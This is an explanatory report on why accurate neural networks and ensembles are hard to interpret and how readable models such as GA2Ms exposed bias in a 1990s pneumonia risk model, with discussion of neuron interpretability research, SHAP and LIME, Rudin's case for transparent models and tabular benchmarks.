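# Interpretability of accurate but opaque models in medicine and transport, and its use in finding bias

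## What makes accurate models opaque, and what bias means here

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from data. Developers choose a general form with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure sets them so that the model's outputs match known answers, called labels, on a large collection of examples. Hospitals use such models to estimate a patient's risk of dying or to read X-rays, and carmakers use them to find pedestrians in camera images. Many of the most accurate models are neural networks, and combining several networks usually raises accuracy a little. These models rarely come with a readable explanation of how they reach an output, though researchers dispute whether a model must be this opaque to be accurate.

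A model is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even with full access to its parameters. A simple formula that a company keeps secret is therefore not opaque, because people could follow it once it was published. A large network stays opaque even after its parameters are published, because they form a list of numbers too long for a reader to make sense of.

A transparent model has a form that people can read directly. *Deep Interpretable Ensembles* (Kook, Götschi and colleagues, 2022) counts linear regression and decision trees among such models, because they have few terms, or terms that add up, and parameters with a meaning of their own. For example, an invented formula for a patient's risk of death within a month might start at -4, add 1.5 if the patient is over 80, and add 0.7 if the patient smokes. The result is the log-odds of death, which is the natural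 logarithm of the ratio of the probability of death to the probability of survival. Zero means that death and survival are equally likely, and a higher number means that death is more likely. Anyone can see from the formula that being over 80 adds 1.5 whether or not the patient smokes.

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand why a model gives its outputs. People can't understand an opaque model by reading it directly, so they usually rely on a post hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces after training. For example, a coloured overlay can mark the parts of an X-ray that most affected the result. The formula above is its own explanation, but a post hoc explanation is separate from the model and can describe it incorrectly.

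### Bias, and why a good average score can miss it

In this report, bias means a systematic error that comes from the data, the labels or the design. It differs from random error, which more data of the same kind would tend to reduce.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid connection with the task. Suppose dermatologists place a ruler beside suspicious moles when they photograph them. A network trained on those photographs can learn to associate rulers with cancer. A group disparity is a difference in a model's error rates between groups of people, as when a pedestrian detector misses children more often than adults.

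Developers normally judge a model on examples held back from training. A common score is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Two sick patients and three healthy ones form six sick–healthy pairs. A model that gives the sick patient the higher risk in five of those pairs has an AUC of 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

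If the held-back examples come from the same clinic as the training data, they contain the same rulers, and the ruler shortcut raises the score. An external test uses data from places that supplied none of the training data, such as scans from a different hospital. It can expose a shortcut, but only if the new place lacks the habit that produced it. If both hospitals photograph suspicious moles with rulers, the network would score well at both.

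A use is safety-critical when a wrong output can kill or seriously injure someone, as in reading a scan for cancer or deciding whether a car should brake. Average scores can mislead in such uses because they weight cases by how common they are, and the cases with the most at stake are often rare. The public skin-lesion dataset that Kook and colleagues used has images and ages for 33,058 patients, and 98.23% of the lesions are benign. A program that labelled every lesion benign would be right 98.23% of the time but would miss all of the roughly 585 cancers. Similarly, one of Kook and colleagues' models ignored both the photograph and the patient's age and gave everybody the same risk, yet on two standard measures of error it came close to a model that used age. They attributed its apparent success to the rarity of cancer in the data.

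AUC would reveal the all-benign program's failure, since a program that cannot rank patients scores 0.5. But AUC is also an average, taken over pairs of cases, so it can be high even when a program does badly on one group. Averages can mislead even when no rare disease is involved. For example, a pedestrian detector might encounter 950 adults and 50 children, and miss 9 of the adults and 11 of the children. It would find 98% of pedestrians overall but miss 22% of the children, compared with just under 1% of the adults.

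Splitting the score by age reveals this problem if someone thought to record age. Shortcuts are harder to find because nobody has a full list of them in advance. This is much of the reason people place hope in interpretability. If someone could see what a model relies on, they might notice the ruler without having suspected it.

### Why a single network is hard to read

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The output, called the neuron's activation, goes to the next layer. The weights make up most of the network's parameters.

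The arithmetic is simple, but there is a lot of it. Even the small skin photographs in the melanoma data, 128 pixels square in three colours, each put 49,152 numbers into the first layer, and image networks commonly have millions of weights after that. A person chose the feature "over 80" in the formula for death within a month, but a network's features come from training, and nobody labels them. A neuron halfway through might respond to a texture, the edge of a rib, the lettering in the corner of an X-ray, or something for which there is no word.

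A concept also need not correspond to any one neuron. For several years, most researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their outputs, regarded this as close to a basic fact about networks. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. This is possible because a space of 1,000 dimensions has only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another but vastly more that are nearly at right angles, so many patterns can share the same neurons with little interference.

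If superposition is the right account, the concepts that share a neuron are more or less arbitrary, and reading neurons one at a time is close to hopeless. Researchers therefore tend to train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts before interpreting them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) still starts from the premise that neurons are polysemantic and that this hinders reading a network's weights directly.

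Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish that view but challenged it in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field had misread its own evidence. The essay's most telling evidence comes from InceptionV1, in which almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced unrelated concepts together in the original network, it should have done the same in the retrained one. According to MIT Technology Review's account of the essay, as summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that the two have in common.

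Cammarata then audited Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Earlier studies of language models had found few interpretable neurons. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small model on a rubric with a maximum of 14, and the median neuron got 0. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. Because a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, Cammarata treats each sign, or "pole", separately. In Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with small related offshoots, another 7% or so had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to growth during training. For example, one neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

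The 90% figure is tentative. Cammarata describes the audits as preliminary, and the figure depends on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job. For example, "Trump" and "MAGA hats" could count as one job or two. Two later studies support the idea more strongly, with tests that depend less on personal judgment about what belongs together.

The first came from Goodfire itself. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those sub-networks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. A judge model given only the description was 95% accurate at telling passages that would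 make the neuron fire from random text. Most neurons had a single dominant role, although some were polysemantic, meaning they had several unrelated roles.

The second came from Anthropic's fellows programme in late November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output, whereas most earlier work had looked at what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic because it fires on both a question about a password-cracking tool and a question about the Gospels, but in both cases it pushes the model toward the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were spread over many neurons, and making the model get a fact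 wrong usually required changing many of them. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could still interpret how the fact was represented.

At least three researchers dispute the new picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks that Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely. *Media Monitor* gives two more objections from the MIT Technology Review article. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings.

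Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because knowing what a part does is different from knowing how the whole reaches a particular output. A measurement from late November gives a sense of that gap. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active to hold the rise in error to 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire paper. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 for each token (a word or piece of a word). At a minute per neuron, a person would need more than two years of full-time work to examine those behind one token in the largest model. Software agents could do much of that reading, as they did for Tigges and colleagues,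 but somebody would still have to make sense of 286,000 descriptions and of how the neurons affect one another.

The autumn's findings seem to change the explanation for why networks are opaque more than they make them less opaque. The older view was that individual neurons were hard to interpret. If Cammarata is right, most neurons are legible, and networks are hard to understand because of how many neurons they have and how those neurons connect. This would help someone looking for a bias, since a neuron that responds to rulers would at least exist to be found. But the evidence so far comes from language models and a general image classifier, and a network for X-rays or driving might be different.

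### Deep ensembles

Developers who want more accuracy, or a better idea of when to distrust an output, often train several networks in place of one. Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*, describe the standard recipe, which they credit to a 2017 paper by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. Each of M networks, the members, trains separately on the whole dataset. Each starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different random order, and so each arrives at a different set of final weights. For a new input x, every member gives a probability for each possible answer y, and the deep ensemble outputs the plain average:

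p(y | x) = [p₁(y | x) + p₂(y | x) + … + p_M(y | x)] / M

An ensemble of five networks performs clearly better than a single network, but going beyond ten adds little further improvement. Training time, running time and memory all grow in proportion to the number of networks, M.

Averaging the members' predictions helps accuracy because the members make partly different mistakes. Kook and colleagues explain that for any convex measure of error, which includes most of the usual ones, the error of the average prediction is never larger than the average of the members' errors. Suppose a lesion is cancer and two networks give it probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Under the standard logarithmic penalty (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the truth), their penalties are 0.105 and 1.204, which average 0.655. The ensemble's probability is 0.6, and its penalty is 0.511. The ensemble is not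 guaranteed to match its best member, which here had a much lower penalty. Kook and colleagues also cite 2022 work by Abe and colleagues suggesting that a single, more complex model may bring a similar gain.

The second benefit is that differences between the networks' predictions can reveal uncertainty. A single network tends to be confidently wrong on inputs unlike its training data, such as a kind of object that the data did not include. An ensemble of four networks that each give a probability of 0.5 outputs 0.5, and so does one in which two networks give 1 and two give 0. In the first ensemble every network is uncertain, while in the second the networks are certain but contradict one another, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

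Thuy and Benoit separate the two cases with entropy, a measure of spread that, for two outcomes, is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 for an even one. They take the entropy of the averaged prediction and subtract the average entropy of the members' predictions. The difference measures how much the members disagree, and it is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. It is always 0 for a single network, so a single network can't give this kind of warning. In a factory or a hospital, staff can set a limit and pass any case above it to a human expert.

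Disagreement among an ensemble's members does not reveal a bias they all share. Their random starts lead them to different solutions, but they all train on the same data. If rulers predict cancer in the photographs, every member will probably learn that association, and the ensemble will then misclassify a harmless mole beside a ruler without any disagreement among its members.

Averaging also makes a model harder to read, even when every member is transparent. Suppose two members each predict an event from yes-or-no inputs a and b, coded as 1 or 0. Member A has log-odds 6a − 2 and does not use b, while member B has log-odds 2b − 3 and does not use a. Neither contains an interaction, which is a term that makes the effect of one input depend on the value of another. Converting the log-odds to probabilities and averaging them gives the following.

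| a | b | Probability from A | Probability from B | Average | Log-odds of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.047 | 0.083 | −2.398 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.194 | −1.424 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.047 | 0.515 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.269 | 0.625 | 0.513 |

Switching b from 0 to 1 adds about 0.97 to the ensemble's log-odds when a is 0 but only about 0.45 when a is 1, an interaction that neither member has. The switch raises the average probability by 0.11 in both cases, but going from 8% to 19% multiplies the odds by about 2.6, while going from 51% to 63% multiplies them by only 1.6. A doctor who carefully read both members' formulas, which are written in log-odds, would conclude that b has the same effect on that scale for everyone, but this is not true of the ensemble, the model actually in use.

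Kook and colleagues propose fixing this by averaging the members on the scale where their effects add up. For a yes-or-no outcome, this can be the log-odds. The two members above then combine into 3a + b − 2.5, and b adds exactly 1 whatever the value of a. The same approach extends to outcomes with several ordered levels and to survival times. The combined model keeps the form of its members, and each of its coefficients is the average of theirs. It is also still guaranteed to do at least as well under the logarithmic penalty as its members do on average.

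They tested this on the melanoma data with ensembles of five networks, repeating the experiment on six random splits of the patients. The best model combined a readable term for age with a convolutional network, the usual type for images, that processed the photograph. Ordinary averaging and averaging on the log-odds scale reached similarly low error, so the ensembles' accuracy apparently did not come from the extra interactions that ordinary averaging creates. The log-odds version also gave a single figure for how much the odds of cancer rise with age. It could not make the photograph's contribution readable, because that part was opaque in every member of the ensemble. If a model relied on rulers in the photographs, that shortcut would be in the image network, and the coefficient for age would not reveal it.

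### How hard an ensemble is to explain

The worked example had two inputs and a table of four rows. With a hundred inputs, the table is too long for anyone to write out, so it matters whether a computer can extract an explanation in reasonable time. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) study this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. They call a type of model computationally interpretable for a given kind of explanation if an algorithm can produce that explanation in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. This definition doesn't cover whether a person would understand the explanation, and a type of model can meet it for one kind of explanation but not another.

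Two kinds of explanation matter most here. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose actual values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. A minimum change is the smallest set of features whose alteration could flip the output. For example, suppose a model raises an alarm when a patient has at least two of fever, cough and rash, and a patient has fever and cough but no rash. Fever and cough together are a sufficient reason, because the alarm stands with or without a rash, but fever alone is not. The minimum change is a single feature, because removing either symptom cancels the alarm.

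A single linear model adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold, so checking a sufficient reason takes one pass. The check holds the chosen features fixed and sets every other feature to the value that pushes the total furthest toward the opposite answer. If the answer stays the same, no other values of the remaining features can change it, so the chosen features are a sufficient reason.

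The method fails with two linear models that vote, because the value of a feature that pushes one model toward "no" may push the other toward "yes". Bassan and colleagues prove the difficulty using the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a given total. Suppose the ensemble outputs "yes" only when both models do. The first model outputs "yes" if the weights of the features present add up to at least 1,000, and the second if the same weights add up to at most 1,000. Each rule is easy to explain, but together they output "yes" only when the weights add up to exactly 1,000, so finding out whether a "no" could ever become a "yes" means solving subset-sum. Sixty features allow about a billion billion combinations, and no known method for subset-sum avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no efficient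 method exists.

Voting makes explanations hard to compute here. Averaging the two linear models' log-odds instead, as Kook and colleagues recommend, gives another linear model, so the single pass works as before. Shrinking the member models does not help. Bassan and colleagues show that explanations stay hard to compute even for ensembles of very small models, as long as there can be many of them.

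A decision tree tests features one after another, and every input ends at exactly one of its end points, or leaves. Three trees with 50 leaves each have at most 50 × 50 × 50, or 125,000, combinations of leaves. A computer can go through all of them, discard those that no input could reach, and find the vote for each of the rest. For any fixed number of trees, the work stays manageable as the trees grow, but each new tree multiplies it by the number of leaves, so the method is useless for a forest of several hundred trees. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are easier to explain than many shallow ones. However, finding the smallest possible sufficient reason, as opposed to checking a proposed one, is hard even for a single tree.

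All of these worst-case results rule out an efficient procedure that handles every ensemble of a given type, but most ensembles in actual use may still be easy. Subset-sum is quick to solve when the numbers are small integers, and the hard instances need weights with many digits. Researchers already use general-purpose logic solvers to compute explanations of this kind for some tree ensembles.

Bassan and colleagues find that explaining an ensemble of neural networks does not belong to a harder class of problem than explaining a single network, which is already hard. This is because a procedure can efficiently rewrite an ensemble of voting networks as one larger network with the same outputs. The theorem does not automatically extend to deep ensembles, which average probabilities instead of voting. Still, a hospital that replaced its five-network ensemble with one of the five would probably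 lose some accuracy, and explanations of the remaining network would still be intractable to compute in the worst case.

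## A pneumonia risk model that ranked asthma patients as safer

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which researchers from several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. They wanted hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients, which costs less and spares low-risk patients the dangers of a hospital stay. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which calculates the log-odds of death as a weighted sum of the features. On a second dataset the networks led by only about 0.02. The researchers decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients despite their accuracy.

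The reason came from a program that learned if-then rules from the same kind of data. Its rules were less accurate than the networks, but anyone could read them. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so the researchers asked the doctors on the project, who thought the pattern was probably real. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) explains that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble early and seek care sooner. Hospitals usually admitted them straight to intensive care, and this treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

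The labels recorded who died after receiving the usual care, but the model was needed to predict who would be in danger without it. If a model ranked asthma patients as safe, hospitals might have sent them home without the treatment that made them safe. Asthma acted much like a shortcut, because it predicted survival for a reason that would disappear once hospitals relied on the prediction. As with the rulers in the skin photographs, tests on held-back patients could not expose the problem, and an external test would probably have missed it too if other hospitals also treated asthma patients urgently. Caruana adds that the pattern would be correct for an insurer forecasting deaths under normal care, so whether it is an error depends on how the model is used.

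The researchers inferred that the networks had learned the asthma pattern because the rule learner had, though nobody had found it in the networks themselves. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthma patients or relabelling them all as deaths. They worried more about what else the networks had learned. The networks were more accurate than the rules, so they might have learned patterns that the rules lacked, including dangerous ones. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have recommended sending them home. The project went ahead with logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

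This caution meant using a less accurate model. On the first dataset, logistic regression put about nine more of every 100 pairs of patients in the wrong order than the networks did. A hospital using its rankings would probably have sent home some patients whom the networks would have flagged. The researchers accepted this measured loss of accuracy to avoid a harm whose size they couldn't estimate. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues tried to show that hospitals no longer had to give up accuracy to avoid such harm.

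### A model made of readable curves

Logistic regression gives each feature a single weight, so an extra year of age adds the same amount at 30 as at 80. A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces each weight with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which in this case is the probability of death. The link function g turns it into log-odds, β₀ is a baseline, and each curve fⱼ gives the score that a patient's value for feature xⱼ adds or subtracts. Caruana and colleagues used an extension called GA2M, which also has terms for some pairs of features:

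g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A pair term represents an interaction between two variables, and people can read it as a coloured grid. In the pneumonia model, the grid for age and cancer shows the highest risk among the youngest cancer patients.

The training program builds the curves from small decision trees that each use one feature. It cycles through the features, fitting a small tree to the remaining errors and adding the result to that feature's curve. It then ranks all pairs of features by how much of the remaining error they could explain and keeps the best few. The pneumonia data had 46 features and so 1,035 pairs, of which the model kept 10, for 56 terms in all. The researchers repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results, which smooths the curves and gives rough error bars. If they averaged on the log-odds scale, the final model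 still has one curve per feature, for the reason Kook and colleagues gave for ensembles.

The program then shifts each term so that its average over the training patients is zero. A negative score therefore means lower risk than the baseline. Centering the terms also makes it simple for a doctor to edit the model, because setting one term to zero or redrawing its curve by hand leaves the others unchanged.

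Caruana and colleagues tested this on the second of the two 1990s datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843. Random forests, which average many decision trees, reached 0.846, and boosted trees, which add trees one after another to correct earlier errors, reached 0.849. The GAM scored 0.854 and the GA2M 0.857.

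These differences are small. The test set probably contained about 470 deaths, which by a standard formula means a chance error of roughly 0.01 in each AUC, though comparisons on the same patients are somewhat more certain. Logistic regression was also at a disadvantage because it used age and other measurements in broad ranges that medical experts had chosen in the 1990s. When the GA2M used the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which is most of its lead.

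The table of results also includes no neural network. Elsewhere Caruana and colleagues put the old networks about 0.02 ahead of logistic regression on this dataset, which would be roughly level with the GA2M, and Caruana's 2017 account describes the networks and the GA2M as equally accurate. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, trained two new networks on the same 14,199 patients and got AUCs of 0.818 and 0.822, but they may have divided the patients differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. More importantly, the networks' lead on this dataset had always been small. There is no GA2M result for the dataset on which they led by 0.09, so the 2015 test doesn't show that a transparent model would have recovered the accuracy given up in the original decision.

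### What the curves showed

The GA2M learned the same asthma pattern as the rule learner. It also lowered the predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, and Caruana's 2017 account adds heart disease. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care again explains the pattern, but they say this needs investigation. Nobody noticed the additional patterns in the 1990s, because the rule learner produced no rules about them. Caruana believes that the networks had learned them, which would justify the researchers' worry about errors they couldn't see.

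Some of the curves reflected how staff recorded the data. Most patients had a value of 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test that can indicate kidney damage, because the hospital had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. The model lowered the predicted risk for these patients, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. If a hospital began testing everyone, healthy patients would no longer get this reduction. Similarly, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, and none had one between 40 and 120, because staff had entered normal rates as 0. If a hospital entered a reading of 80 instead, the model would estimate the patient's risk from a part of the curve where it had no data.

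The age curve was mostly what doctors would expect, but it jumped at 67 and 86 and fell after 100. The jump at 67 might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, and the one at 86 might mean that doctors treat very old patients differently. The fall after 100 may be due to chance, because so few patients were that old. Doctors can't tell from the curve whether these explanations are right, but they can see which ages to investigate.

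This example shows how a term affects a decision about an 86-year-old who has asthma and is breathing fast. The baseline of −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk, and the age score of +0.35 come from Caruana and colleagues. The asthma score of −0.2 comes from *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), which trained a GAM on the same patient data. The scores for breathing rate and for the redrawn asthma term are invented.

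| Term | As trained | Asthma term deleted | Asthma term redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Fast breathing | +0.45 | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| Asthma | −0.20 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Total log-odds | −1.60 | −1.40 | −1.10 |
| Probability of death | 16.8% | 19.8% | 25.0% |

The last row comes from the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). If the hospital admitted everyone with a predicted risk above 18% (also an invented number), it would send this patient home using the model as trained, but admit them using either edited version.

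### Explaining the network after training

Researchers now have tools for examining a network like the one from the 1990s. Shapley values are among the best known. In game theory, they divide a payoff among players according to what each contributes. For a model, the players are the features and the payoff is the difference between its output for one patient and its average output. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S have this patient's values and the other features take values from other patients. Adding feature i to the set changes the output by v(S with i) − v(S). This change depends on which features are already in the set, so the Shapley value of feature i is the average change over all possible orders of adding the features.

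Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network uses only asthma and breathing rate, and predicts an average risk of 10%. For a patient with asthma and fast breathing, setting only the asthma gives 7%, setting only the fast breathing gives 24%, and setting both gives 15%. Asthma changes the predicted risk by −3 points if it is set first (from 10% to 7%) and by −9 if it is set second (from 24% to 15%). Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, −6. Fast breathing adds 14 points if it is set first and 8 if it is set second, so its value is +11. The two values add up to +5, the difference between the patient's 15% and the average of 10%.

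The 46 features form about 70 trillion possible sets, so SHAP, the standard software for this method, estimates the values from a sample. Another popular method, LIME, explains one prediction at a time. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) describes how LIME creates many altered versions of a patient's data and records the opaque model's output for each. It then fits a simple model, such as a linear formula, to those outputs, giving more weight to the versions most like the original. The simple model is the explanation for that patient, and it may be wrong for others.

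Shapley values would probably have exposed the asthma problem. If the researchers had computed them for every asthma patient and found that most of the values for asthma were negative, they would have had direct evidence about the network instead of having to infer its behaviour from the rule learner. The same calculation could have revealed the patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease. Tan and colleagues did something similar with one of their own networks, averaging the SHAP values at each level of a feature to draw a curve. The curves captured the general trends but missed detail. An additive model they trained to imitate the network reproduced its scores more accurately, with a typical error of 0.35, compared with 0.46 for the SHAP curves.

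This might still not have been enough for the researchers to trust the network. A summary with one curve per feature averages the effect of any interaction over all patients, so a pattern that affects only a small group can almost vanish. For example, pregnancy isn't one of the 46 features, so a network that underestimated the risk of pregnant women would have to do so through a combination such as being female, being under 40 and having certain blood results. The averaged curves would barely show this. A GA2M could not contain such a three-way combination, because its terms involve at most two features.

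*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest developer can make both methods produce harmless-looking explanations for a model that discriminates by race. This gives a hospital that buys a model another reason for caution. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this kind of deception.

### Rudin's case for transparent models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that when the stakes are high, people should build transparent models from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones. One of her reasons is that an explanation can't be completely faithful to an opaque model. If it reproduced everything the model computes, people could use the explanation and discard the model, so a useful explanation has to be simpler than the model and wrong in some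 cases. If it agrees with the model for 90% of patients, it is wrong about the model for the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which patients those are.

An explanation can also match a model's outputs while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race could match the outputs of a score that doesn't. Rudin thinks this may have happened. An explanation can therefore lead people to see a fault the model doesn't have, as well as to miss a real one. A saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that mattered most, doesn't show what the network did with those parts.

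The other part of the argument is that transparent models are usually almost as accurate as opaque ones. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features such as age and blood pressure. On a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while reading the results and correcting the data improved it significantly. The pneumonia case supports the idea that readable models expose faults in data, but correcting that model would tend to lower its measured accuracy, because asthma patients in the test set really did survive more often.

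Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect accurate transparent models. Rudin uses the term "Rashomon set" for all possible models whose error is within a small margin of the best one's. This set may be large, because limited data can't single out one best model. Very different methods, such as forests and neural networks, often perform about equally well on the same data, which suggests that the set is often large. A large and varied set probably includes some simple models. Rudin presents this as an argument from plausibility, but the 2015 results fit it well, with five methods scoring between 0.843 and 0.857.

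Equally accurate models can still disagree about individual patients. One might lower the predicted risk for patients with asthma while another ignores asthma, and their AUCs would barely differ because few patients have it, so a hospital can hardly use accuracy to choose between them. I think this is the stronger half of Rudin's argument, since a readable model at least lets doctors see which one they have.

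Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate transparent model exists. A weaker version would require developers to report how accurate the transparent alternatives are. Rudin concedes that building a good transparent model can take more computing and expert time, but thinks the extra effort is worth it to avoid a flawed decision.

Size also limits how much people can learn from a transparent model. Caruana and colleagues trained a second GA2M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features. It was practically as accurate as boosted trees (0.7833 against 0.7835), but it had more than 4,000 terms. The researchers presented the six largest terms for each of three patients and did not try to review the whole model. In a model that large, a term like the one for asthma could easily go unnoticed.

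### Accuracy on images, text and tables

Rudin's argument is harder to apply to images, because a single pixel has no meaning on its own. A GA2M for the small skin photographs described earlier would need 49,152 curves, one for each colour value of each pixel, and could choose from 1.2 billion pairs of these values. A doctor would learn nothing from a curve for the redness of one pixel, since a mole can appear anywhere in the picture. Text has a similar problem, because a model that gives each word its own readable weight would treat "no sign of pneumonia" as a mention of pneumonia. Weld and Bansal conclude that transparent models perform far worse than deep networks on images, audio and text.

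For images, Rudin proposes a network with a prototype layer. During training, the network selects parts of the training images as typical of each class, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow. To classify a new image, it scores how closely each part resembles these prototypes and adds up the weighted scores. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. In *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, Bektaş and Gönen (2025) recommend prototypes for medicine too, along with networks that first predict concepts people recognise and then base the output on those concepts.

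These designs make the last step readable, but a neural network still computes the similarities or the concepts. A dermatologist would immediately notice a ruler in a prototype for cancer, but if the prototype showed a mole under one clinic's lighting, they might not realise that the network was matching the lighting. For images, Rudin has shown that a partly transparent network can be accurate, which is a weaker claim than the one about tables.

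Transparent models perform about as well as boosted trees on tabular data. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 datasets. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used form of GA2M, had the best average rank at 2.75, ahead of two versions of boosted trees at 2.80 and 3.20. The EBM did especially well on the 16 synthetic datasets. On the 24 real ones, the better version of boosted trees scored 0.9094 and the EBM scored 0.9080, a difference that would rarely matter to a hospital.

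But boosted trees are no longer the strongest competitor. When *TabArena* (2025) launched as a continuing benchmark for tables, tuned neural networks and boosted trees took the top places. Tabular foundation models have since overtaken them. These large networks train on many tables in advance and can then make predictions for a new table from its labelled examples, without further training. In September 2026, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported first and second place for two versions of one such model. By November, *TabAbax* (2026) ranked another, Kumo-Tabular, first among 99 methods on 51 datasets. Kumo-Tabular's Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons, was 1,957, against 1,577 for the older TabPFN-2.6, a gap that corresponds to winning about 90% of the time.

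Elo ratings depend on how often a method wins and ignore the margin, so they can make small differences look large. A better measure for a hospital is how much error a new model removes. An AUC of 0.857 is 0.143 short of perfect, and removing a tenth of that shortfall would raise it to 0.871. That would match the GA2M's gain over logistic regression in 2015. A direct test is needed to show whether a foundation model would achieve this on the pneumonia data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) still describes GAMs as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

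Rudin's claim therefore looks less secure as a general rule than it did in 2018, although it may hold for many individual datasets. This favours the weaker proposal, under which developers would have to measure the difference each time. They would also need to try several transparent methods. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared such methods on 216 datasets and found that EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as death, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which would do best.

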